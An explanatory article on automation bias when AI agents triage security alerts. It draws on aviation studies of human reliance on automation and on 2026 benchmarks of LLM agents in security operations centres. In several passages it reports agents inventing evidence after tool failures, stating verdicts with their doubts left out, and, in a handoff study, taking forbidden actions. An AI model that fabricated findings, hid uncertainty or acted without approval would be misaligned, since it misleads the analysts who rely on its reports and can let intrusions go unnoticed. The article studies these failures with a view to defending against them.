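# Automation bias in security work done by AI agents

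## Security alerts, AI agents and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists measured it in the 1990s, largely in simulated cockpits, where a computerised monitor improved its users' performance overall but worsened it on the few events the monitor got wrong. The same problem now arises in computer security, where organisations have begun to use AI agents to investigate possible attacks. These agents are language models that choose their own next steps and use tools such as log searches. The agent writes up what it found and recommends a decision, and a person is meant to check it. The usefulness of that check depends as much on the numbers of real and false alerts as on the agent or the person.

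### Alerts and triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the main sources of alerts. Intrusion detection systems inspect traffic for signs of attack. Endpoint detection and response software runs on individual laptops and servers and records which programs start and what they do. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from across the organisation, keeps them searchable, and raises its own alerts when a rule matches.

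The first decision about each alert is triage, in which an analyst either closes it as harmless, usually with no further review, or escalates it for closer investigation by a person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI agent in a university's SOC, describes triage as the way a SOC fulfills most of its responsibility. A mistaken escalation mostly wastes somebody's time because the alert gets a second look, but a wrongly closed alert may never come up again.

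Security teams receive far too many alerts to examine each one carefully. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the number at upwards of 3,000 a day for enterprises and cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. To cope, analysts skim by severity and write blanket suppression rules, which ignore or close all alerts of a given kind. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, they also rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign, which is a kind of automation bias even when no language model is involved.

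Most alerts come from harmless activity, such as employees mistyping passwords or traveling abroad, or administrators scanning their own networks. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, and when it is low, even accurate triage produces surprising results. In a hypothetical example, 30 of a day's 3,000 alerts are real attacks, a base rate of 1%, and the person or machine doing the triage correctly classifies 90% of the attacks and 90% of the harmless alerts.

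| | Judged malicious | Judged benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 27 | 3 (missed attacks) | 30 |
| Harmless activity | 297 (false alarms) | 2,673 | 2,970 |
| Total | 324 | 2,676 | 3,000 |

A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack judged benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity judged malicious. Detection engineers also use "false positive" for an alert that fires on harmless activity, but the table counts the judgements made after the alert. Only 27 of the 324 malicious judgements, one in twelve, are right. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise points out that, because collisions are rare, a car's warning system can have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds.

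The benign column is more worrying for reviewers, because only one judgement in 892 is wrong. A reviewer who rechecked fifty a day would come across a missed attack about once every eighteen days on average and agree with the system the rest of the time, which makes it hard to stay suspicious. A headline accuracy figure doesn't help much either, since a system that closed every alert would score 99% here and miss all 30 attacks.

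### Joining events into one account

A single alert seldom shows whether an attack has happened, so analysts look for correlations, which are claimed links between separate events that make them part of one story. Suppose an employee's account logs in at two in the morning from a country where the employee has never worked. Four minutes later, a program nobody has seen before starts on the employee's laptop, and a minute after that, the laptop connects to an unfamiliar server. An analyst who linked these events would read them as a break-in, in which an intruder with a stolen password has installed a tool and is now controlling the laptop from outside.

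The same events also fit a business trip. The employee logs in from a hotel, the laptop picks up an overdue software update, and the updater contacts its manufacturer. Every log entry is accurate in both versions, but the links between the events differ, and each link is an inference that needs its own evidence. An analyst has to establish whether the login session started the program, and whether that program or another one opened the connection. The evidence may be spread across three logs with different formats and clocks that disagree. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) note in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* that early investigation typically requires this kind of correlation by hand, which usually takes a long time. This largely explains why security teams want to automate it.

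### From fixed scripts to agents

SOCs have long used automation. A typical script escalates an alert if the network address is on a list of known bad ones and the affected machine is important. The weakness of such tools, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests language-model agents on triage, is that they follow a predefined procedure and do not adapt the investigation to what remains unresolved. In the case of the late-night login, a script might find nothing recorded against the server's address and stop there, without finding out which program made the connection.

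An AI agent can gather more evidence about an alert before judging it. Eilertsen and colleagues built a simple workflow that does this. It starts with an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour" and a statistical overview of the network logs. A first call to a language model chooses up to four prepared database queries, may write one more, and picks keywords for a text search through the remaining logs. A second call summarises the results. A third uses the summary to return a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for more evidence, with a limit of two passes. Eilertsen and colleagues regard this workflow as less than fully autonomous. The agent in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* has more autonomy and can run an investigation on its own. It follows the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning about the information it has and using a tool to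 find more.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the older approach of fixed rules with a language-model agent on six synthetic alerts, four of which represented real threats. The rules caught three of the threats, the agent caught all four, and neither raised a false alarm. Simulated handling time fell from 7.5 minutes with the rules to 6 with the agent. The test illustrates the contrast reasonably well, but the difference in detection comes from a single alert, so it provides almost no evidence about performance in a working SOC.

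Replacing scripts with agents also changes the reviewer's job. Anyone can read a script to learn what it never checks, but an agent takes a different path through each case and then gives the analyst a few confidently written paragraphs explaining its reasons. To judge those reasons, the analyst needs to know which searches the agent ran and which obvious ones it didn't.

### Misuse, disuse and bias

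The vocabulary for what can go wrong between people and automation owes much to a 1997 paper by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley. They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and distinguished it from three faults. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people still involved.

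Disuse is the opposite of automation bias, but the same team can show both. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections did not consider the base rate. An analyst who learns that eleven in twelve malicious verdicts are wrong will start to dismiss them, and will sooner or later dismiss a correct one. The same analyst may also trust the agent too much when it reports no attack.

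Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied overreliance on automation under the name "automation bias" and divided it into two errors. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated instruction without verifying it or despite contradictory information. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. In a security operations center, an analyst makes a commission error by closing the alert for a real attack on an agent's recommendation, despite contrary evidence in the logs. The analyst makes an omission error if the agent's report leaves out a second infected machine and the analyst never looks for one.

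The classic experiment measured both. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who each flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required a button press. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted on six others.

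On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen in front of them. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. But the aid also introduced new errors, concentrated in the events where it failed. This tradeoff is awkward for a SOC, because its average accuracy can improve even when it misses the one attack that matters.

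The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still made errors by following it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that people hand over the checking along with the task.

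Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the display. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but nothing reduced omissions. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with no career or employer at stake, so the exact rates may not hold for professionals. Experiments on security analysts came much later.

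Researchers had mostly treated automation bias and complacency as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency is a lapse in monitoring that appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias concerns the decision. An analyst with forty open cases who never opens the agent's search history is complacent. If the analyst opens it, sees a gap and still accepts the agent's verdict, that is automation bias. The two overlap in practice, and the review explains both in terms of attention. A person may follow bad advice because they never looked at the contrary evidence, because they looked and discounted it, or because they looked without taking it in. Putting more evidence on the screen helps most in the first case.

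### The bias in security work and with current AI

Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday, of the University of Tulsa, brought these ideas together for SOCs in a 2024 review of 48 articles, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. It describes itself as the first to discuss SOC automation in terms of bias, complacency and trust. Some of the articles argue that security is too uncertain to do without human oversight, while others favor systems that respond with as little human intervention as possible. The review draws on them to derive requirements for tools, which should justify their recommendations, show the options they rejected, and disclose both their reliability over time and their confidence in the current case. Reliability and confidence are different, because a good record on thousands of routine alerts is little evidence that a tool is right about an unusual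 one. These requirements are sensible, but the review does not test whether analysts who get all this information catch more mistakes.

A companion review, *Humans and Automation*, recommends more automation for well-defined processes and for well-understood, less severe threats, with analysts handling ambiguous cases. This division is hard to apply to triage, because triage is how a SOC finds out which kind of case it has. An intruder who behaves like a travelling employee, for example, would be sorted with the well-understood cases. The review also warns that analysts may not use a good tool if they cannot interpret it.

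Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, want experienced analysts to remain at the core of the process, and they count training in the automated systems among the conditions for success. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent all accidents or errors. Analysts may also dislike sharing work with an agent that investigates while they approve. When Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, the analysts preferred work that was either entirely human or fully automated and showed little interest in anything in between.

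This older work does not show that people treat a language model as they treated a cockpit alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, finds that the bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated. Its most detailed example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

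The finding about effort matters most for a SOC because approving a verdict can take one click, while overturning it may mean repeating the investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* argues that, for the employer, automation defeats its purpose if checking it takes more effort than handling the case by hand. Whoever deploys an agent therefore wants checks that take little effort, but those checks are only useful if they still find mistakes.

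Bengio and colleagues also report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after some months of working with it, which suggests that the skill needed for checking may fade. They note that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, and that long-term studies are scarce. Possible remedies include accurate expectations of what a system can do, designs that make people think slowly, and "reliance drills" that periodically test staff for overreliance. They add that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so most of these remedies take away some of the benefit by making people do the work anyway. The examples come mainly from aviation, medicine, writing and data labelling, so applying them to security is partly an argument by analogy.

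The analogy is close enough to show how an error could spread. In the example of the late-night login, the login could instead come from an intruder. The agent finds a software update in the deployment records and links the new program to it, although the update went to a different group of machines. It writes a convincing verdict that the alert is benign, explaining that the employee is on a trip and the program is a routine update, and cites a log entry for each point. The analyst, who has seen hundreds of such verdicts turn out right and has forty more alerts waiting, approves it. The SOC closes the alert and adds a suppression rule for the program, while the intruder stays connected. The case file lists the program as a known update. When the program appears on a second laptop a week later, another agent searches past cases and cites that entry as evidence.

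## Investigating an alert: how an agent reaches a confident wrong conclusion

An AI agent investigating an alert reads it, chooses a search, reads the result, and then either searches again or writes its verdict. A mistake at any step affects later steps, because each search depends on how the agent interpreted the last result. Such mistakes are also hard to spot afterwards, since a language model writes as fluently about a guess as about a solid finding.

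### Reading the alert

Besides describing what happened, an alert usually includes the name of the rule that fired, a severity score, and links to background reading on the kind of attack the rule is meant to catch. The agent receives all this as one block of text and has to work out which parts are observations about the machine in question.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the study of an agent in a university SOC, describes one such error. A Windows computer had contacted a public website that tells visitors their own network address. The site is harmless, but some password-stealing malware uses such sites to report a victim's address, so a detection rule flags connections to them. As documentation, the alert linked to a page about one such malware sample on VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus results on files. Nothing connected that sample to the computer. The agent looked the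 sample up anyway, reported it as though it were on the computer, named the malware, and wrote that the traffic matched its behaviour. The analyst closed the alert as benign.

Most of what the agent wrote was true. The sample was malware, and malware of that kind does contact such sites. But the agent wrongly linked the sample to the computer, and looking the sample up made the report more convincing without testing that link. The agent had also searched the computer for matching programs, which did test the link, and its own draft noted that the search had found none.

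An alert also leaves out what is normal for the organisation. In the same SOC, the agent returned "uncertain" on 15 alerts about a tunnelling service, which makes a computer reachable from the internet. Analysts closed all 15 as benign because they knew that students at the university run their own devices and that it is normal for them to set up tunnels. The agent couldn't get that information from any of its tools, so "uncertain" was a reasonable answer.

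An agent that doesn't know local practice can also miss an attack. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, describes a new service appearing on ten servers at once. The agent should compare this with the approved installation request, but in a company where administrators install first and file the paperwork later, that request doesn't exist yet. The agent will then either interrupt people constantly or one day mistake a real attack for routine engineering.

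### Choosing where to look

A badly chosen search can miss an attack that is plainly in the logs. In directory enumeration, for example, an attacker requests many guessed page addresses from a web server to see which ones exist. A particular guess may appear in the log only once, so an agent that searches for that page finds only the request that raised the alert. A search for the sender's network address would reveal the attacker's other requests. AIDA, the remedy proposed in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, missed an attack in this way.

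Sometimes the logs an agent needs to establish what happened don't exist. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing logs by reconstructing attacks from published reports, mixing them with ordinary activity, and then removing some of the logs. The full set of logs was enough to establish 97.3% of the attackers' actions. Logs from individual computers alone were enough to establish 85.3%, and network logs alone 37.3%.

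Across eleven models and seven logging conditions, the agents also retrieved sufficient evidence for an average of only 44.3% of the actions that the remaining logs could establish. In one case, a web server's own logs showed which program had created a suspicious file on it. With full logs, the agent found these records by searching the server. When the network logs were missing, the server's records were still intact, but the agent queried a missing web-access log and never found them, even though it had a list of the sources it could use.

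Agents also tend to look where the alerts point. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the disks of ten compromised servers and the alerts from a security product. Only 30 to 40% of the attackers' actions were of a kind that triggered alerts, and the rest left less noticeable changes to files and settings. On average, the models scored 75.4% on detecting things like malicious files and processes, but 58.8% on the mechanisms that intruders install to survive a reboot or a cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, with 79.0% on detection, but no model fully detected and resolved the problems on any server. Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7, also did the scoring, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

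### Clocks and identities

Accurate records can still mislead an agent that puts them in the wrong order or attaches them to the wrong person. Antipov lists everyday problems such as a server whose clock runs slow, another that records local time without a time zone, and a third that stopped sending logs long ago. In the late-night login example, the logs show an unfamiliar program starting on the laptop four minutes after a login from abroad. If the laptop's clock is five minutes fast, the program actually started a minute before the login, so the login cannot have caused it.

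Even small timing discrepancies can make it hard to find the right event in a log. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, built part of their test from a large public dataset of staged attacks. They found that the times in the dataset's official account often differed by seconds from those in the logs, and twenty seconds of those logs can run to more than 7,000 lines. They therefore also matched events on other details, such as process numbers, file names and network addresses.

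Identifying the person behind an alert takes several steps. In the university SOC, a log search returns an internal network address, a second system shows which device held that address, and a third shows who registered the device. Networks assign addresses temporarily, so the second lookup depends on having the correct time. If the agent has the wrong timestamp, it can identify the wrong device, and then the wrong person, without any of its tools reporting an error. On 12 of the 108 tickets in the study, the agent's tools returned nothing, and the analyst had to fill in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand.

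### Empty and broken results

A search may find nothing because nothing happened, because the organisation never collected the relevant log, because the agent searched under the wrong name or for the wrong hour, or because the tool failed. These cases can all look the same to the agent, but only the first is a reason to close an alert.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a tool call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or unsuitable information without adequate warning. In its example, a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". In a security investigation, the login that mattered could be among the 9,000 records the agent never received.

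Agents often fill gaps in their data with something plausible. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6 and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, typically because the agent accepted the bad data when it first arrived. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents that received an explicit failure signal reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude.

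That fix is easy when a tool crashes or times out. But *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect when it has failed. If a log is missing a day, a query on it will still run without an error.

An agent can also fabricate details when no tool is broken. On one of the tunnel alerts in the university SOC, the agent flagged as suspicious a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address had the same form as those the rule looks for, and the analyst only discovered the fabrication by asking where it had come from.

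### Five designs and 1,247 alerts

The most detailed evidence on how agents handle empty searches comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced in October 2026. It replays four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent starts with only one alert, which it must either escalate or close. Before deciding, it can retrieve related alerts, search for an account or address, count alerts by type, look for unusual patterns, and match machine identifiers to hosts.

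The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were related to the attack. The researchers tried five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each design investigated every alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations. Some of the counts below are calculated from the study's published rates.

| Design | How it investigates | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
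|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
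| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest design did best, and the most elaborate one did worst despite processing more than six times as much text. All five designs missed the same 26 attacks, but at least one design caught each of the other 199. So most of the misses depended on how the agent investigated, not on the alert being impossible to judge.

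Much of the difference depended on whether the searches returned any records. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts (69 of 70) when its searches found nothing, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one search found something. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents closed nearly all harmless alerts whether or not the searches found anything.

In the study, an empty search gave the agent almost no evidence that an alert was harmless, so it didn't justify closing the alert. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 937 were harmless and 211 (18.4%) were attacks, compared with a base rate of 18.0% in the sample. Among the alerts that agents closed after finding at least one record, about 9% were attacks.

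The error is easy to overlook because most of these closures were still correct, and at a base rate of 1% nearly all would be. Reviewers would see a long run of correct verdicts, each with a sentence like "no related suspicious activity found".

Further searching often led to worse decisions. On attack alerts, ReAct escalated 86.5% of the time when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Harder alerts probably produce more empty searches, so the empty results may not account for the whole drop. But several empty searches should not count as separate pieces of evidence if they all failed for the same reason, such as a missing log or a misspelt account name. On the 120 attack alerts where ReAct and Direct-Prompt both found records, they performed about equally well, escalating 79 and 85 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often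 found no records.

Having the agent review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 that had been wrong and spoiling 79 that had been right. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Self-Refine made the agent more suspicious, raising its false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification led it to dismiss real attacks, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records. It was rereading the same evidence along with its own earlier reasoning, and had little to go on except a prompt to reconsider.

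The agents also stopped too soon when stopping was riskiest. Closing an alert should take more evidence than escalating it, since a closed alert may get no further review. But ReAct averaged 1.24 successful searches before escalating an alert and only 0.92 before closing one. Agents can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a test of question answering with an unreliable search tool, most agents kept searching after judging five results in a row useless, and five of the seven stopped to answer on at most 7% of the questions. In both tests, the agents had trouble using what they had learned from a search to decide sensibly whether to continue.

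ALERT-BENCH has serious limits as a guide to real SOCs. The comparison covers one attack scenario and one model, which is now old. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A script that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten all five agents, with five missed attack alerts and no false alarms. Nobody could have known to write that script in advance, however. Nearly all the attack alerts record an intruder probing a website rather than breaking in. A SOC with a public website sees such probing all the time and might deliberately close many of these alerts.

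The miss rate of 40% or more is therefore a poor estimate of how much an agent would miss in other settings. The finding about empty searches is more likely to generalize, because it concerns how the agents handled missing evidence, and none of the five designs included a check that the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

### Results from newer models

The study tested newer models only inside AIDA, so it doesn't show how the five designs would perform with a 2026 model. Results from other tests are mixed. Eilertsen and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, in their simple workflow, was 100% accurate on easy attacks such as brute-force password guessing.

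Anand and colleagues found the opposite problem from the one in ALERT-BENCH. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 51 scenarios of attacks and ordinary activity. The models received the relevant logs directly and didn't have to search for them. On the triage task, with the logs in a condensed format, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught all ten attacks. But in the part of the test drawn from public data, Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log as malicious, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Judging by their explanations, the models reacted strongly to odd file names and high volumes of activity.

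The two studies used different models, prompts and attacks, so the contrast proves little by itself. But it fits the idea that agents miss attacks mainly because they fail to retrieve the evidence, and that a model that has the evidence is more likely to be too suspicious. Retrieval has improved a good deal. In the *APTInvestBench* tests, GPT-6-Astra found sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the attackers' recoverable actions when it had every log available, the best logging conditions in the study, compared with 59.0% for MiniMax-M3 and 16.4% for a fixed set of starting queries. GPT-6-Astra still failed to find sufficient evidence for about one recoverable action in five.

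### Counting one event three times

An agent can also go wrong when it has plenty of evidence, if several of its findings come from the same source. Bayes' rule shows how large the error can be. The rule is easiest to use with odds. We start with the odds that an alert is a real attack and, for each new signal, multiply them by how many times more likely that signal is in an attack than in harmless activity.

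Suppose that 1% of alerts are attacks, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The agent finds three signals, each ten times likelier in an attack:

1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000/99

Odds of 1,000 to 99 are a probability of 91%, which is enough for most people to lock the account. But the multiplication is only valid if the signals are independent, meaning that once you know whether there was an attack, seeing one signal doesn't help you predict the others.

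In the late-night login, the signals might be an alert about a new country, another about travel faster than any flight, and a raised risk score for the account. All three may rest on a single lookup that placed one network address in a foreign country, even though they come from different tools and seem independent. If that lookup is out of date, all three are wrong. When the signals share a lookup, the agent has only one independent signal, so the odds of an attack are 10 to 99, a probability of 9%.

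The same mistake can lead an agent to clear an intruder. Suppose the evidence so far makes an attack as likely as not, and the agent then finds three signs that the unfamiliar program is a routine update, each ten times likelier if the activity is harmless. If the agent treats the signs as independent, it will put the chance of an attack at about one in a thousand. But if all three were copied from one deployment record, they count as only one sign, and the chance is one in eleven, which is too high to close the alert. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such errors are particularly likely to persist, because models more often adopted wrong information when it matched an answer they already found plausible.

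Real signals usually fall between independent and identical. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact weights for a simple case in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent, and as one if they are copies. They count as about 1.7 when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and about 1.3 when it is 0.6.

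One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, which Shao and colleagues tested on current models. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases and gave worse answers as a result, because their answers without it had been almost exactly right. The instruction also worsened the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies. Applying the rule to every case can therefore discard good evidence. The prompts also told the models how strongly the reports depended on each other, whereas an agent in a SOC has to work out for itself that three alerts come from one lookup.

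Other experiments show that models are easily misled about whether sources are independent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, accepted a false news claim 71% of the time when copies of one report came from three outlets, and never when all three copies came from the same outlet. Alerts from three security products with different names might well have a similar effect when they share one source. Recognising the common origin doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models could identify two medical papers as reports of the same clinical trial and still give the second one too much credit.

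### Writing the verdict

In the last step, the agent turns its findings into a recommendation, and it can leave out much of its remaining doubt. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 91.7 to 100% of cases when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. When the practical prompt requested a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only 1 response in 200 included the warning.

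The scenarios were about companies adopting AI, so applying them to security requires some extrapolation. But a SOC also asks its agent for practical advice, and the links in an account of an attack are mostly causal claims, such as that the login session started the program. If the same pattern holds, a model that would list the gaps in the evidence for a researcher will tend to omit them for a busy analyst.

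Okumura also found that a short request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the models' caution in 71.4 to 100% of cases. This is consistent with the poor results of self-review in ALERT-BENCH. Okumura measured whether the models acknowledged the limits of the data, while ALERT-BENCH measured whether models changed their verdicts in the right direction. A model can acknowledge the limits of its data without having any new evidence to correct its verdict.

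Asking the agent for a confidence score is not a reliable way to tell whether its conclusion is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared the stated confidence of six models with their accuracy at identifying an author's age. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship. The scores differed more between models than between right and wrong answers. Guessing an author's age is a narrow, unusual task, and models may judge their own security work better. But until somebody has checked an agent's scores against its record on similar alerts, an analyst has little reason to treat "90% confident" as a 10% chance of error.

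## Passing findings from one tool or agent to the next

One agent's conclusion often becomes another agent's starting point. A developer may have one agent search the logs, a second link the events and a third write the verdict. Even an agent that works alone takes in conclusions from other software, such as a file's reputation score. The receiving agent usually gets the conclusion without the search behind it. If the first agent was unsure, the second can't tell, and it builds on the conclusion as though it were established.

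### How doubts get lost

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss with an agent choosing between three search queries. Whether the agent puts 95% on the first query or splits 36%, 34% and 30% across the three, it sends the first query, and the search tool receives the same text. Similarly, in the late-night login, an agent that is nearly certain the unfamiliar program is a software update and one that only slightly prefers that explanation to malware can both write "the program is a software update".

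Adding a confidence score helps only partly. *LProp* (2026), which proposes a way to carry uncertainty from one step of an agent's work to the next, notes that a score alone leaves out the alternatives a later step would need to revise the decision. An agent that receives only "70% confident" can't know that the other 30% is remote-control malware. Shi and colleagues tested several kinds of handoff using Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, which answered each question 20 times with the help of web search. They measured its uncertainty by how much the answers varied, then trained predictors to recognise the uncertain cases from what the model passed on. The predictors did best with data from the model's internal state, and worse with the answer alone, a score or a written description of the doubt. But many commercial models don't expose their internal state, and an analyst couldn't read it anyway,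 so a SOC mostly has to rely on what the agent writes down.

An agent's written finding can also lose its force when another agent rewrites it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in 1,296 trials in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each trial, a reviewing agent had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing approval for sending a document outside the company. A second step rewrote the finding as a handoff note, and another agent read the note, but not the full policy, before choosing an action.

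When the finding was passed on unchanged, it was never weakened and no agent took a forbidden action. Summarising it over several simulated steps weakened it in 97.2% of trials and led to a forbidden action in 31.9%. Leaving the unresolved approval to the next agent weakened the finding less often, in 76.7% of trials, but led to a forbidden action in 60.8%. The handoff often still mentioned the missing approval, but described it as a formality or as something to look into later.

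Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, running each through two versions of the acting agent. Before the repair, the agents recognised the reason to stop in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. The full finding consisted of an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Restoring all four parts raised recognition to 99.2% and eliminated the forbidden actions. Restoring everything except the instruction to stop raised recognition to only 40.6%.

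Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, even though the weakened handoff wasn't repaired. But that handoff stayed in the record, where another agent could use it. The tasks were synthetic, and some of the rewriting conditions added pressure such as a deadline, so these rates don't predict how often a working SOC would lose a finding. They do suggest that a handoff should state any restriction and what would lift it. For example, "Some laptop logs are unavailable" is much weaker than "do not close this alert until someone has recovered the laptop logs from before 02:10".

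Once a claim has lost its caveats, it can spread from agent to agent. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent receives the original request and everything earlier agents wrote, so later agents still read the early mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a single false claim can lead to a false consensus, where the share of agents accepting it rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this happens when agents treat each other's output as premises, when repetition looks like support, and when a system stores unverified claims and reuses them. The paper recommends recording where each claim came from. An agent that reads "known update" in three reports could then see that all three copied it from one deployment record.

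### Assurances and warnings

How carefully a model checks a finding depends partly on whether the finding is reassuring. The best evidence comes from software auditing, where a model looks for security flaws in source code with help from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) varied what the tool reported while keeping the code the same. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a function with a known flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits.

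The models audited functions with no notes, with various true notes, or with false ones. A false assurance said that the code contained a safety check that was missing. For example, a note might say that line 12 checks for negative numbers when it only returns an error code. A false warning, which Liu and Gao call a false alarm, said that a check was missing from the repaired function when it was there. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind. To isolate the effect of the falsehood, Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function.

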